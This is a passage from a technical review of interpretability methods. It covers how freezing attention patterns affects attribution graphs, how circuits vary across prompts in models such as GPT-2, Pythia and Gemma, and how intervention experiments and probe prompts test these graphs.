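They also built graphs in which the query and key subcomponents are nodes. In the text "< u , v >", the model has to predict the closing bracket. The graph shows that information about the opening bracket reaches "v" in one attention layer and helps form a query in the next layer that attends back to the opening bracket. A frozen graph would leave out the effect on the query.

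However, these edges are gradients measured on one prompt, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that effects such as a saturated softmax, which already puts nearly all the weight on one position, can make them "unrepresentative" of how two parts interact more generally. In the toy head, for example, the gradient greatly understated the query feature's effect when that feature was at 6. Calculating more accurate interactions is still future work.

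The bracket example also shows how easily a graph can look complete when it isn't. A version with 14 subcomponents predicted the closing bracket correctly when everything else was switched off, but failed when the adversarial procedure switched some of the other subcomponents back on. The graph the researchers trained to withstand this procedure had 158 subcomponents.

### What an explained pattern says about a second prompt

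An explanation of an attention pattern that is based on the activations on one prompt still holds only for that prompt. For example, a full explanation of the toy head's weight of 0.88 on its first prompt wouldn't predict its weight of 0.12 on the second, because the query feature that matches the rival on the second prompt was inactive on the first.

A researcher can calculate the strength of the missing query-key match from the weights, and so could in principle list every pair of features. But Luger and colleagues use a dictionary of 10 million features for Haiku, which allows up to 100 trillion pairs per head. Many of these pairs never occur together. For example, the query feature for answering a multiple-choice question is never active with the key feature that the same head uses for sentiment. A useful rule therefore has to combine the weights with evidence about which features occur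 together. It also has to account for the softmax.

Some of the methods offer pieces of such a rule. Multi-token transcoders and Lorsa have units that stay the same on every prompt, but only Lorsa's units compute their own attention. Lee and colleagues' directions apply across a family of prompts, and Luger and colleagues have tested a few rules for individual heads in Haiku. Bushnaq and colleagues come closest to a full set of parts for a whole model, and the 720 pairs in a layer are few enough for people to inspect. So far they have done this only for a four-layer model.

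## The view that circuits differ between prompts anyway

Even if researchers could explain every attention pattern, they might still find a different circuit on each prompt, because a model may solve the same task in different ways. On this view, some of the differences between prompts come from the model itself, and a circuit for a single prompt may be the right thing to study. Frozen-attention graphs are poor evidence either way, since researchers have to build them one prompt at a time. Methods that let attention respond are more informative. If their circuits also change from prompt to prompt, freezing can't be the only cause.

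### Tracing attention without a replacement model

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) present such a method, called ACC++. It uses a single run of the original model, without transcoders or a second prompt for comparison. The researchers start with the components that directly affect the logit of the correct answer. For each attention head among them, they find the earlier components that made it attend where it did, and repeat this for any heads among those until no attention is left to explain.

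To explain one head's attention, they apply singular value decomposition to its query-key matrix. This splits the attention score into separate channels:

$$W_{QK}=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^T, \qquad s_{ij}=\sum_k (x_i^T u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^T x_j)$$

Each channel *k* pairs a query-side direction $u_k$ with a key-side direction $v_k$, and $\sigma_k$ is its strength. In GPT-2 Small, every head has 64 channels. The stream $x_i$ is itself a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the researchers can treat each combination of a component and a channel as a candidate signal. If $o_c$ is the output of component *c* at position *i*, its signal in channel *k* adds

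$$c_j=(o_c^T u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^T x_j)$$

to the score of each position *j*. The contributions of all the candidates add up to the full set of scores. For models with bias terms or positional rotation, the researchers adjust the stream vectors first, so each head still needs only one decomposition.

They then rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, after the softmax. They scale all the scores up together from zero to their real values, with *t* running from 0 to 1, and give each candidate the credit

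$$\int_0^1 A_{ij}(t)\Big(c_j-\sum_{m\le i}A_{im}(t)\,c_m\Big)\,dt$$

where $A(t)$ is the attention pattern at each stage. A candidate gets credit for raising the score of position *j* by more than it raises the scores of the competing positions. One that adds the same amount to every score gets no credit, so it can't come out on top as it could in QK attribution.

Finally, the researchers remove the highest-ranked candidates one at a time, recompute the softmax after each removal, and stop when the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become the signals in the circuit. On most of the English prompts, the threshold is 2.5 times an even share, or 0.125 for a token that can attend to 20 positions. They repeat this for the key side, where they remove each candidate from all the competing positions at once.

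This kind of circuit would include the toy head's query feature, which has no edge in a frozen graph. With two positions and a multiplier of 1.5, which the researchers use for their multilingual prompts, the threshold is 0.75. Removing the query feature's signal lowers the attention weight from 0.88 to 0.50, below the threshold, so the signal counts as a cause.

The edges in an ACC++ circuit represent influences on where heads attend, but not what the heads copy from there. When an MLP writes a signal, the method doesn't trace what made the MLP write it. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and lowering it gives a larger circuit. An ACC++ circuit therefore complements a frozen-attention graph more than it replaces one.

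### How large and how readable the circuits are

Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ mainly on indirect object identification, a standard task in interpretability research. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and should continue with "Mary". The circuits for this task are small enough to inspect:

| Model | Average nodes | Average edges | Interpretable signals | How circuits group |
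|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 85 | 154 | 63% | By the order of the names |
| Pythia-160M | 76 | 147 | 50% | By the wording |
| Gemma-2 2B | 87 | 215 | 31% | By neither, cleanly |

The earlier version of the method gave Gemma circuits with an average of 7,086 edges. It approximated the softmax with a linear function and searched for components and channels separately. The newer version changes both, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the reduction came from changing how the softmax is handled. Circuits for other tasks can be even smaller, averaging 8 nodes and 7 edges when Gemma chooses a gendered pronoun.

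The signals also affect the models' answers. Removing subsets of them changed task performance far more than removing random signals did, even though the residual stream barely changed.

The percentages for interpretable signals come from an automated test. One language model wrote a short description of each signal, based on the 40 text excerpts where the signal was strongest. A second model then read 20 of those excerpts mixed with 20 random ones and judged which fitted the description. A signal counts as interpretable if the second model accepted the real excerpts statistically significantly more often than the random ones. This is a low bar, as the median accuracy was 70% for GPT-2, 65% for Pythia and 60% for Gemma, and guessing would give 50%. The share of interpretable signals is also lowest in the largest of the three models, which is a bad sign for using the method on much larger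 ones.

### One task, several circuits

To find out how much the circuits vary, Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts for the task. They used 15 wordings, each with the two names in either order, and traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly. They described each circuit as a set of edges labelled with the channels they use, and measured the distance between two circuits with the Jaccard distance:

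$$d(a,b)=1-\frac{|a\cap b|}{|a\cup b|}$$

The distance is 0 for identical circuits and 1 for circuits with nothing in common. A clustering algorithm then grouped the circuits without any information about the prompts' formats.

GPT-2's circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for prompts that name the giver first, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", and one for prompts that name the recipient first. Wording made no clear difference within either group. Pythia's circuits formed many smaller groups based on wording, with little sign of a split by name order. Gemma's circuits separated somewhat by name order, but several groups mixed both orders and many wordings. The researchers suggest that Gemma is sensitive to finer details of the prompt than the ones they varied.

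They compared a typical circuit from each of GPT-2's two groups. Both used the same late head to copy the recipient's name to the output, but different signals determined where that head attended. The two circuits' combined signals had a cosine similarity that was negative on the query side and about zero on the key side. In the Jack and Kelly prompt, four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers label "second item in a parallel pair". Another head wrote a matching signal at the final "to", so the late head attended to "Kelly". When the recipient comes first, that signal can't identify the right name, and the head relied on more general cues about parallel structure. In both circuits, the same five MLPs marked the recipient as a proper noun, which also helped the late head attend to it.

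This is fairly good evidence that GPT-2 directs the head differently in the two formats, but the labels are less reliable. A language model wrote them, and many of the excerpts that the label "second item in a parallel pair" is based on come from code and mathematics, where the second item might be the 2 in a pair of variables numbered 1 and 2.

The Pythia circuits include a case where it makes obvious sense for the circuit to differ between prompts. In one wording, two people "were working at" a place, and in another they "were commuting to" it. The second wording adds a "to" before the final one, where the model has to supply a name. On the typical prompt with this wording, one head also marked the final "to" as coming before a noun phrase, which seems to help the model tell the two uses of "to" apart. Better tracing should not make this step appear in the circuit for "working at", because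 that prompt has only one "to".

The threshold could create some of these differences. An edge is either in a circuit or not, so a small change in attention can add or remove it. The threshold also depends on the number of tokens up to that point, which varies with the wording. But the same rule didn't produce groups by wording in GPT-2, so the threshold alone probably doesn't explain Pythia's groups.

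In GPT-2, prompts with 15 different wordings shared enough of their circuits to fall into the same group, so these results don't show that every prompt has its own circuit. The natural unit in that model is a format, and one prompt can serve as an example of it. There is more reason to work prompt by prompt in Gemma, because nobody has found the formats that its circuits follow.

### Four languages, mostly the same components

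Franco and colleagues repeated the analysis on mGPT, a multilingual model, with 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Most of the same heads and MLPs appeared in the circuits for all four languages. When they also took the channels into account, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The model therefore seems to use some signals shared by all four languages and others specific to one.

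Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others, as one might expect of closely related languages. Across the six pairs of languages, the average distance between circuits correlated with measures of how much the languages differ in syntax (0.83) and how distantly they are related (0.88). In Gemma, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. Franco and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive because six pairs are very few and, in Gemma, four other measures of linguistic distance showed no significant correlation.

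The multilingual result can also support opposite conclusions. Someone who listed only the components would conclude that the model uses one circuit in every language, but listing the signals would show four overlapping circuits.

### How the unit changes the answer

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this effect on a larger scale. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. For each model and task, they found circuits for 1,000 prompts by keeping the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks in one analysis and single MLP neurons in the other.

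Their measure of consistency is reuse. They collect the units that appear in at least half of a task's circuits, and calculate what share of each prompt's circuit these common units make up. Median reuse depended enormously on the unit:

| Unit | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

EAP-IG and RelP both estimate how much each unit matters. A model seems to use nearly the same circuit for every prompt in a task when measured with EAP-IG, but a new one almost every time when measured with RelP.

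The high figure for whole components means little more than that the model uses nearly all its MLP blocks on every prompt. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and a 10% circuit contains 24 components. For addition under EAP-IG, an average of 23.7 of those 24 were MLP blocks. Other tasks gave similar circuits. Under EAP-IG, removing one task's common components reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's did. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

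The few neurons that recur across prompts can matter a great deal, even when most of each prompt's circuit lies outside them. Removing them reduced the models' accuracy more than removing the same number of random neurons did, and the difference was about half of the original accuracy.

Li and Subramani also sum each unit's scores over all positions in the prompt, so a head counts as the same unit even if it attends to very different words on different prompts. Their figures for whole components therefore can't show whether attention works the same way across prompts, which ACC++ measures with its channels.

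### Two attribution methods, one of which freezes attention

EAP-IG and RelP treat attention differently. EAP-IG compares each prompt with an altered version that has a different answer. It estimates a unit's importance by multiplying the change in its activation between the two versions by a gradient, averaged over five points between them. This is an ordinary gradient of the model's output, calculated without holding attention constant. RelP multiplies the same change by a different gradient, which treats the attention patterns as constants.

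Neuron reuse is about as low with ordinary gradients as with frozen attention, so circuits look prompt-specific at the neuron level even without freezing. Reuse of whole components was about ten points lower with the method that freezes attention, as one would expect if freezing made circuits look more prompt-specific than they are.

But RelP also differs from EAP-IG in other ways. It holds the normalization denominators constant, replaces the slopes of the activation functions, halves some gradients inside the MLPs, and evaluates everything on the altered prompt instead of averaging over several points. Any of these differences could account for the ten points. Changing the attribution method also altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG's circuits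 for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### Features and the problem of splitting

Attribution graphs use features, which might have been a good compromise between components and neurons. Li and Subramani have only preliminary results for features, from one model, Gemma 2 2B. Using sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer, they found a mean reuse of 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model. Most of the increase came from addition, where reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. For Boolean logic and the science questions, reuse stayed between 2% and 5%. Reuse of whole components was above 90% on every task.

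On indirect object identification, Li and Subramani removed the 256 features common to at least half the prompts, and the model's accuracy stayed at 100%. Removing each prompt's own most important features made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If they are right, a circuit built only from the shared features would leave out the step that produces the answer. On addition, however, removing the shared features reduced accuracy to zero, so this division doesn't hold for every task.

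Ameisen and colleagues found no feature active on all twelve of the prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", which looks like an extreme case of low reuse. Frozen attention can't have caused this, because freezing doesn't change any activations on an unaltered prompt.

The dictionary might have caused the "during" result, though. Larger dictionaries tend to split one general feature into several narrower ones. Suppose the model had a single direction for saying "during", and the dictionary split it into separate features for wars, meals, seasons and meetings. Twelve prompts spread over these topics would have no feature in common, even though the model did the same thing on all of them. The result is therefore weak evidence about the model until someone rules out splitting.

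Li and Subramani made a limited check of this kind by repeating their analysis with dictionaries four times as large, on the three tasks with the highest reuse. Reuse stayed the same for two tasks and fell slightly for addition. Splitting doesn't seem to explain much of the low reuse in Gemma, at least between these two sizes. Anthropic's dictionaries for Haiku are far larger, so the check doesn't settle the "during" case.

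### A shared core in the probe study

Palit and colleagues also looked for features that recur across prompts. They built graphs of what makes a probe detect a concept, using 100 prompts for each of four concepts, and selected the features that best predicted the probe's score. These features appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The researchers conclude that the circuits differ in their peripheral features but share a stable core.

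The ratio may make the core sound larger than it is. A random feature from a large dictionary appears in few graphs. If it appeared in 2% of them, a feature 6 times as common would still be missing from 88%. The comparison also favours features that recur, because a feature that was rarely present would have done little to predict the probe's score.

Some individual features recur often, but not always because they are relevant to the task. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases, and it was about equally active on positive and negative prompts. Palit and colleagues think it detects the type of text, which for these prompts was film reviews. A feature in 71 of the reasoning graphs responds to questions that compare two options, so it may reflect how the dataset phrases its questions. Toxicity is a better example of a core of task-relevant features, since a feature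 for insults about people's intelligence appeared in roughly half the prompts and shifted the probe's score considerably.

These graphs use cross-layer transcoders, so the study can't show how the circuits would vary without a replacement model. It is still some evidence that graphs for different prompts are related. The part they share may often represent the type of prompt, as the shared features did for indirect object identification.

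### How much freezing is to blame

The evidence suggests that freezing attention causes little of the variation in circuits between prompts, although it hides some of the reasons for that variation. The same features would be active without freezing, and attention weights also change from prompt to prompt in the original model. In the banana example, graphs that accounted for attention would still have differed between the two prompts, but they would have shown that the colour caused the difference.

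Freezing could affect the comparison because pruning tends to drop features that matter only by directing attention. Restoring them would make the graphs look more alike if the same features direct attention on many prompts, but even less alike if the features differ, as in GPT-2's two circuits. In the ACC++ results, the two formats differed most clearly in the signals that direct attention, which makes the second outcome more plausible for indirect object identification. Most other tasks lack comparable evidence, and none of these measurements comes from a model with more than 4 billion parameters.

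It is also unclear what should count as a different circuit. The model's weights are the same on every prompt, so two circuits could be branches of one larger mechanism. For the toy head's two prompts, a researcher who knew only the active features would report two circuits, while one who knew all the query-key matches could describe a single rule that covers both. Finding prompt-specific circuits therefore doesn't rule out a more general mechanism.

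A controlled experiment could measure the effect of freezing directly. Researchers would use the same model, prompts and dictionary to build two sets of graphs that differ only in whether attention can respond. They would then compare how much the graphs in each set overlap between prompts, matching the graphs for size because pruning alone changes the overlap. A simpler version would run RelP twice, changing only whether it freezes attention patterns or uses ordinary gradients through the softmax. None of the studies discussed here makes either comparison.

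## What interventions show when attention is held fixed

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing features in that model and checking whether the effects match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns at their recorded values during these tests too, and acknowledge that their results leave out any change in attention that an intervention would have caused. Defenders of freezing can call this the right test, because a frozen graph is only meant to describe what the model does given its attention patterns. Critics can reply that the test confirms the effects of those patterns without testing the mechanism that produced them.

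### Constrained patching

Changing a cross-layer feature is harder than it sounds because the feature writes to many layers. Adding a multiple of its output vector at each layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and part of layer 3's output in the original model results from layer 2's output. Altering both outputs would then cause part of the change in layer 3 twice, once directly and once through layer 2.

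Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the unaltered prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers and a new activation for the feature, such as zero or the negative of its original value.
3. For each layer in the range, work out what the MLP output would be if only this feature's contribution changed, and hold the output at that value.
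4. Run the rest of the model with its real MLPs and the recorded attention patterns.

MLPs inside the intervention range can't respond to the change, so its effects aren't counted twice, while MLPs after the range respond as usual. Iterative patching also recomputes the features inside the range. This captures more of the intervention's consequences, but errors can cascade because it repeatedly encodes and decodes features.

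With constrained patching, the result depends on where the patched range of layers ends. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features work mainly through features such as "say _A" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. If the range covers those layers, the later features can't respond, and suppressing "Analytics" has less effect on the output. For each group of features, the researchers used the range that had the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to test whether a group matters, but it overstates the typical effect. The result also depends on the strength of the intervention. Reversing the sign of the "say _A" group, which contains only one feature, had a minor effect. The researchers had to set the feature to −5 times its original value to see a clear effect.

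### Direct edges and knock-on effects

When attention is frozen, some of these tests are almost impossible to fail. Suppose the patched range ends at the target feature's layer. Every MLP output before the target and every attention pattern is then fixed, so the source can affect the target only through the linear paths that the edge weight already sums. If we halve the activation of the toy head's source feature, its input to the target must fall from 2.64 to 1.32.

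Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen, and that confirmation is guaranteed when the intervention range ends at the target's layer. They regard knock-on effects as the real test. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates feature B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. Suppressing A will suppress B almost automatically, but the effect on C and the word depends on the original model's MLPs, which may not behave as the transcoder predicts.

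"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" includes a graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, with one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 also suppressed the rest of the last-digit pathway, but left the size pathways mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98 instead of 95, getting only the last digit wrong. Freezing attention didn't guarantee this result, so the result is evidence for separate pathways.

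The experiment is weaker evidence about how the model chose the new digit. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining number twice. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into these digits.

Tests of knock-on effects also depend on the recorded attention patterns. Information that moves between token positions is still multiplied by attention weights from the unaltered run. If the intervention would have changed where the model attends, the experiment can't detect that change.

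### What the 2025 scores measure

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs more systematically, on 20 prompts. They removed each feature in turn, patching its own layer and the next two, and measured how much every later feature changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores, which cover paths of every length, was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it would be 1 if the pairs with more influence always showed larger effects, and about 0 if the two rankings were unrelated.

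The graphs therefore gave a fairly good idea of which features affect which others. But the score doesn't test whether the graphs correctly show an effect as positive or negative, because the influence measure has no sign and the researchers used the absolute size of each change. The score also includes pairs with direct edges, where agreement is close to automatic. A separate score for pairs that interact only through other features would be more informative.

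The researchers also plotted influence against effect for three of the paper's example prompts and found relatively few pairs with low influence and a large effect. This doesn't show that the graphs miss little, because an experiment with frozen attention can't detect the effect of a feature that works by redirecting attention. For example, the toy head's query feature has no edge to the target, and intervening on it with attention frozen would have no effect on the target, so the graph's prediction would be counted as correct.

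In another test, the researchers made the same change at one text position in the local replacement model and the original model, then measured how the effects differed at each later layer. Some changes altered an earlier feature, and others added a feature's encoder vector or a random vector to the residual stream. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. The paper's appendix gives a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to 0.8 for the largest dictionary.

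We can use these two numbers to see what kind of error the replacement model makes. Suppose the error is measured relative to the squared size of the real effect. A prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 then has an error of at least

$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

even if its size is ideal. An average error of 0.4 is close to that, which suggests that one layer later the replacement model gets the size of the effect roughly right and most of the error is in its direction.

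Agreement got much worse over more layers. The direction gradually became less accurate, and errors in size could become enormous, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is the normalization denominators, which the local replacement model holds constant.

The original model's attention patterns were also frozen for this comparison. The scores therefore measure how well the transcoder's features and the other fixed quantities predict the model's response, but not how much accuracy is lost by fixing attention. If the original model had recomputed its attention, it could have responded in ways the local replacement model can't, and agreement would probably have been lower.

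### Changing the toy head's source feature

In the toy head, the source feature affects the target in two ways. The head copies it to the target's position, and it also helps determine how much the head attends to the source's position. On the first prompt, the attention score on the source equals the source's activation, because 0.5 × 2 × $a_s$ = $a_s$. The rival position has a score of 0, so with recomputed attention the target's input from the source is

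$$1.5\,a_s\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_s}}$$

With frozen attention, it is $1.5 \times 0.88\,a_s$, which is a straight line. The two agree at the original activation but separate as the intervention gets larger:

| Source activation | Input with attention frozen | Recomputed attention weight | Input with attention recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (doubled) | 5.28 | 0.98 | 5.89 |
| 2 (original) | 2.64 | 0.88 | 2.64 |
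| 1 (halved) | 1.32 | 0.73 | 1.10 |
| 0 (removed) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −2 (reversed) | −2.64 | 0.12 | −0.36 |

When we halve the source, its input to the target falls to 1.32 with attention frozen. With attention recomputed, it falls to 1.10, because the head also attends less to the source's position. The frozen experiment gets the direction right but underestimates the fall by about a seventh.

The last row, where the feature's sign is reversed, is more worrying. A feature never has a negative activation in normal use, but Ameisen and colleagues often reverse a feature's sign to test whether it matters. With attention frozen, this sends an input of −2.64 to the target. If the head recomputed its pattern, it would give most of its attention to the rival, and the target would receive only −0.36. Real interventions are often larger than this, since the researchers say they often need large negative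 multiples to change an output and inject features at well above their usual activations. Larger interventions take the model further from the run that supplied the attention patterns.

Removing the source completely gives an input of 0 either way, so this edge would show no difference. Other edges would still change, because the attention weight on the rival would rise from 0.12 to 0.50 and anything the head copies from there would arrive about four times as strongly.

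Switching to a different prompt is a larger change of the same kind. We could turn the toy head's first prompt into its second by removing the query feature and adding one that matches the rival. With attention frozen, the source's input to the target would stay at 2.64. If the head recomputed its pattern, the input would fall to 0.36, as it does on the second prompt. Confirming the edge at every source strength in the frozen column therefore doesn't show that it will hold on another prompt.

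### When other heads compensate

Researchers sometimes have reason to hold attention fixed, because a model whose attention is free to change can respond in ways that hide the mechanism under study. Kamath and colleagues found this when they tested how Haiku repeats the name "Aunt Sally".

Stopping the repetition required steering the QK circuits of many heads at once. When the attention patterns of the unsteered heads were frozen, steering fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. The suspected cause is a "hydra head" effect, in which one head stops attending to a position and a head in a later layer starts attending there instead.

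Suppose a second head in a later layer also connects the toy source to its target. It normally supplies an input of 0.20, which brings the target's total to 2.84. If we switch off the first head and hold the second head's pattern fixed, the total falls to 0.20. If the second head's pattern can change, that head might attend more to the source and supply 1.50. The first head would then seem to supply only 1.34, about half of the 2.64 it really supplied.

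Both measurements are correct. The one with attention frozen shows how much the first head contributed on this prompt, while the one with attention free to change shows how much the target depends on having that head. Someone explaining how the model produced "Sally" probably wants the frozen measurement, and someone trying to stop the model from repeating names needs the free one.

The "Aunt Sally" experiment worked only because some heads were not frozen. Steering acted only on the steered heads' QK circuits, so those heads had to recompute their attention patterns. Freezing every head would have removed the intervention's effect. The experiment therefore supports freezing the heads that might compensate, but not the heads whose attention needs explaining. The evidence for compensation is also limited to a brief note about one prompt, with no exact figures, and Kamath and colleagues leave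 a fuller study to future work.

Parts of a model other than attention heads can also compensate for an intervention. Ameisen and colleagues point out that initially inactive features might become active and dampen its effect. The MLPs after the patched range can do this even when attention is frozen.

### Running each intervention twice

The most direct way to settle the disagreement is to run every intervention twice, once with the attention patterns fixed to those from the unaltered prompt and once with the model recomputing them. Everything else stays the same, including the patched layers and the strength of the intervention. The difference between the results is the part of the effect that depends on changes in attention.

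The toy examples show three possible outcomes:

| Intervention | Change in target's input, attention frozen | Change in target's input, attention recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the source feature | −1.32 | −1.54 |
| Remove the query feature | 0 | −1.14 |
| Switch off the first head, with a second available | −2.64 | −1.34 |

The frozen experiment is a fair approximation in the first row, misses a cause entirely in the second, and in the third isolates a contribution that the free experiment partly hides.

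A real intervention could do several of these things at once. If redirected attention strengthened an effect and compensation weakened it by the same amount, the two runs would agree even though attention mattered a lot. Researchers could check for this by recording how the attention patterns changed, or by adding runs where only some heads recompute their attention. Kamath and colleagues did something similar when they froze only the unsteered heads.

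Testing a small set of interventions takes little compute, because each one needs only one more run of the model. Choosing the interventions is harder. If researchers test only the features in a pruned graph, they will miss those that work purely by redirecting attention, since pruning tends to remove them. They would need to sample from all the active features, on prompts they hadn't chosen for being easy to explain. Close agreement between the results with frozen and recomputed attention would support the view that freezing is usually harmless. If recomputing attention often changed the result, even for graphs that looked complete, that would support the critics.

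The open-source library *circuit-tracer* makes this practical on models that anyone can download. It uses iterative patching by default and also offers constrained patching and a version for direct effects. The paper introducing it doesn't specify which of these hold attention fixed, so researchers would need to check before comparing results. The library builds by default on TransformerLens, a toolkit for reading and changing a model's internal values, and allows arbitrary interventions, so researchers can control the attention patterns themselves. The paper covers models with up to 14 billion parameters, and version 0.5.0 of the library also lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion.

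In one of the library's demonstrations, Gemma 2 2B has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and its graph includes features for Texas. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues set those features to −4 times their original values and injected features for California at 10 times the values they had on a similar prompt about Oakland. The model's most likely answer changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%. This is good evidence that the state features affect which capital the model names. But the changes are large, so it would be useful to know how much of the result depends on how the experiment handles attention.

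Some published experiments come close to the paired test. In the banana experiment, Kamath and colleagues steered colour features only on the query side of the heads, and the answer flipped. That steering would have had no effect with every attention pattern frozen, so the result of the frozen run is already known. Their multiple-choice experiments similarly steered "correct answer" features on the key side. This is strong evidence that attention controlled the answers, but it covers only a few prompts. *DifFRACT* let attention respond when it tested its frozen graphs, but it didn't repeat those interventions with attention frozen, so its results can't show whether the changes in attention helped or interfered.

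## What one prompt's explanation says about other prompts

An attribution graph explains one output, but researchers usually want to know how a model produces similar outputs in general. Someone who graphs how a model names the capital of Texas probably hopes to learn how it names capitals. The graph supports that broader conclusion only if the same parts of the model are active on other prompts, so the researcher needs to know what activates them.

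### Single cases and types

Philosophers of science distinguish a single-case mechanism, which produced one particular event, from a type mechanism, which produces events of a kind. (They call the first a token mechanism, which has nothing to do with text tokens.) An account of how one house caught fire describes a single-case mechanism, while an account of how faulty wiring starts fires describes a type mechanism.

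Machamer, Darden and Craver define mechanisms in *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000) as entities and activities organized so that they are "productive of regular changes". On this definition, a chain of causes that came together only once hardly counts as a mechanism. But Stuart Glennan argued in *Ephemeral Mechanisms and Historical Explanation* (2010) that many historical events come from short-lived arrangements of causes, and that these arrangements are mechanisms too. Holly Andersen defended regularity in *The Case for Regularity in Mechanistic Causal Explanation* (2012), but in a broader form that covers how regular a mechanism is and where in it the regularity lies.

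Andersen's question about where the regularity lies is useful for attribution graphs, largely regardless of who is right about the word "mechanism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers in this tradition have mostly avoided strict definitions. In the toy head from earlier sections, the regularity lies in the strengths of the OV connection (1.5) and the query-key match (0.5), both of which training fixed. The activations and the rival position's score vary from prompt to prompt.

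In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward calls a relationship invariant if it continues to hold when someone intervenes on the things it relates. Invariance comes in degrees, because a relationship can hold under some changes and fail under others. The toy head's frozen edge implies that the target's input from the source is 1.32 times the source's activation. This holds under any change to the source as long as attention stays fixed. It is slightly wrong if attention can respond to the change, and on the second prompt it gives 2.64 when the real input is 0.36. A formula that also includes the attention scores holds on both prompts.

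### The conditions for recurrence

A frozen graph can therefore be correct about part of what happens on a single prompt. On the toy head's first prompt, the source did give the target an input of 2.64 through this head. A general claim would have to include the conditions under which this happens, and the source being active is not sufficient.

The correct condition is easy to calculate for the toy head. Suppose the target needs an input of at least 1 to become active and the source has an activation of 2. The attention weight $A$ on the source's position then has to satisfy

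$$1.5 \times 2 \times A \ge 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A \ge \tfrac{1}{3}$$

With one rival position, this is the same as a condition on the two attention scores:

$$s_{\text{source}} - s_{\text{rival}} \ge -\ln 2 \approx -0.69$$

The source activates the target unless the rival's score is more than 0.69 higher than the source's. The source leads by 2 on the first prompt, so the target is active, and trails by 2 on the second, so the target is inactive. The QK circuit determines both scores, and therefore whether the mechanism recurs on another prompt. The frozen graph's weight of 0.88 shows that the first prompt met the condition, but not which features made it do so or what would stop another prompt from meeting it.

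Steps within a single position don't need attention, so a graph built with frozen attention patterns is a better guide to them on other prompts than to steps between positions.

### Whether the parts carry over

Defenders of single-prompt graphs can reply that a graph doesn't need to reveal the mechanism for a whole type of prompt to be useful on other prompts. It may reveal a reusable part, such as a feature or an OV connection. That part exists on other prompts because the weights don't change, but one prompt may not be enough to tell what it does there.

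One prompt often leaves a feature's meaning unclear. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) tests features on additional prompts, using Gemma 2 2B and factual prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A feature that is active on the final "is" could represent that word, something about Texas, or the answer that comes next. To help tell these apart, a language model wrote four or five probe prompts for each graph, keeping a similar sentence pattern but varying the concepts. Across the probes, one such feature was active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so Birardi and Paulo labelled it "Say (capital)".

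Fixed rules then sort the features into four roles: detectors of one word, detectors of a family of related words, features for a relation, and features that promote a particular output. For example, a feature counts as a detector of one word if it is most active on the same word in at least 80% of the probes. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by trying to swap one answer for another. On a prompt about one city, they reversed the features labelled for that city, its state or its capital, and injected the corresponding features from another city's graph. If features found on the Dallas prompt make the model answer "Austin" to a question about Oakland, their effect carries over to a second prompt. They did not freeze attention during the test, so frozen patterns can't have caused the result.

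| Type of fact | Pairs | Labelled features, default setting | Labelled features, best setting | Random features, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

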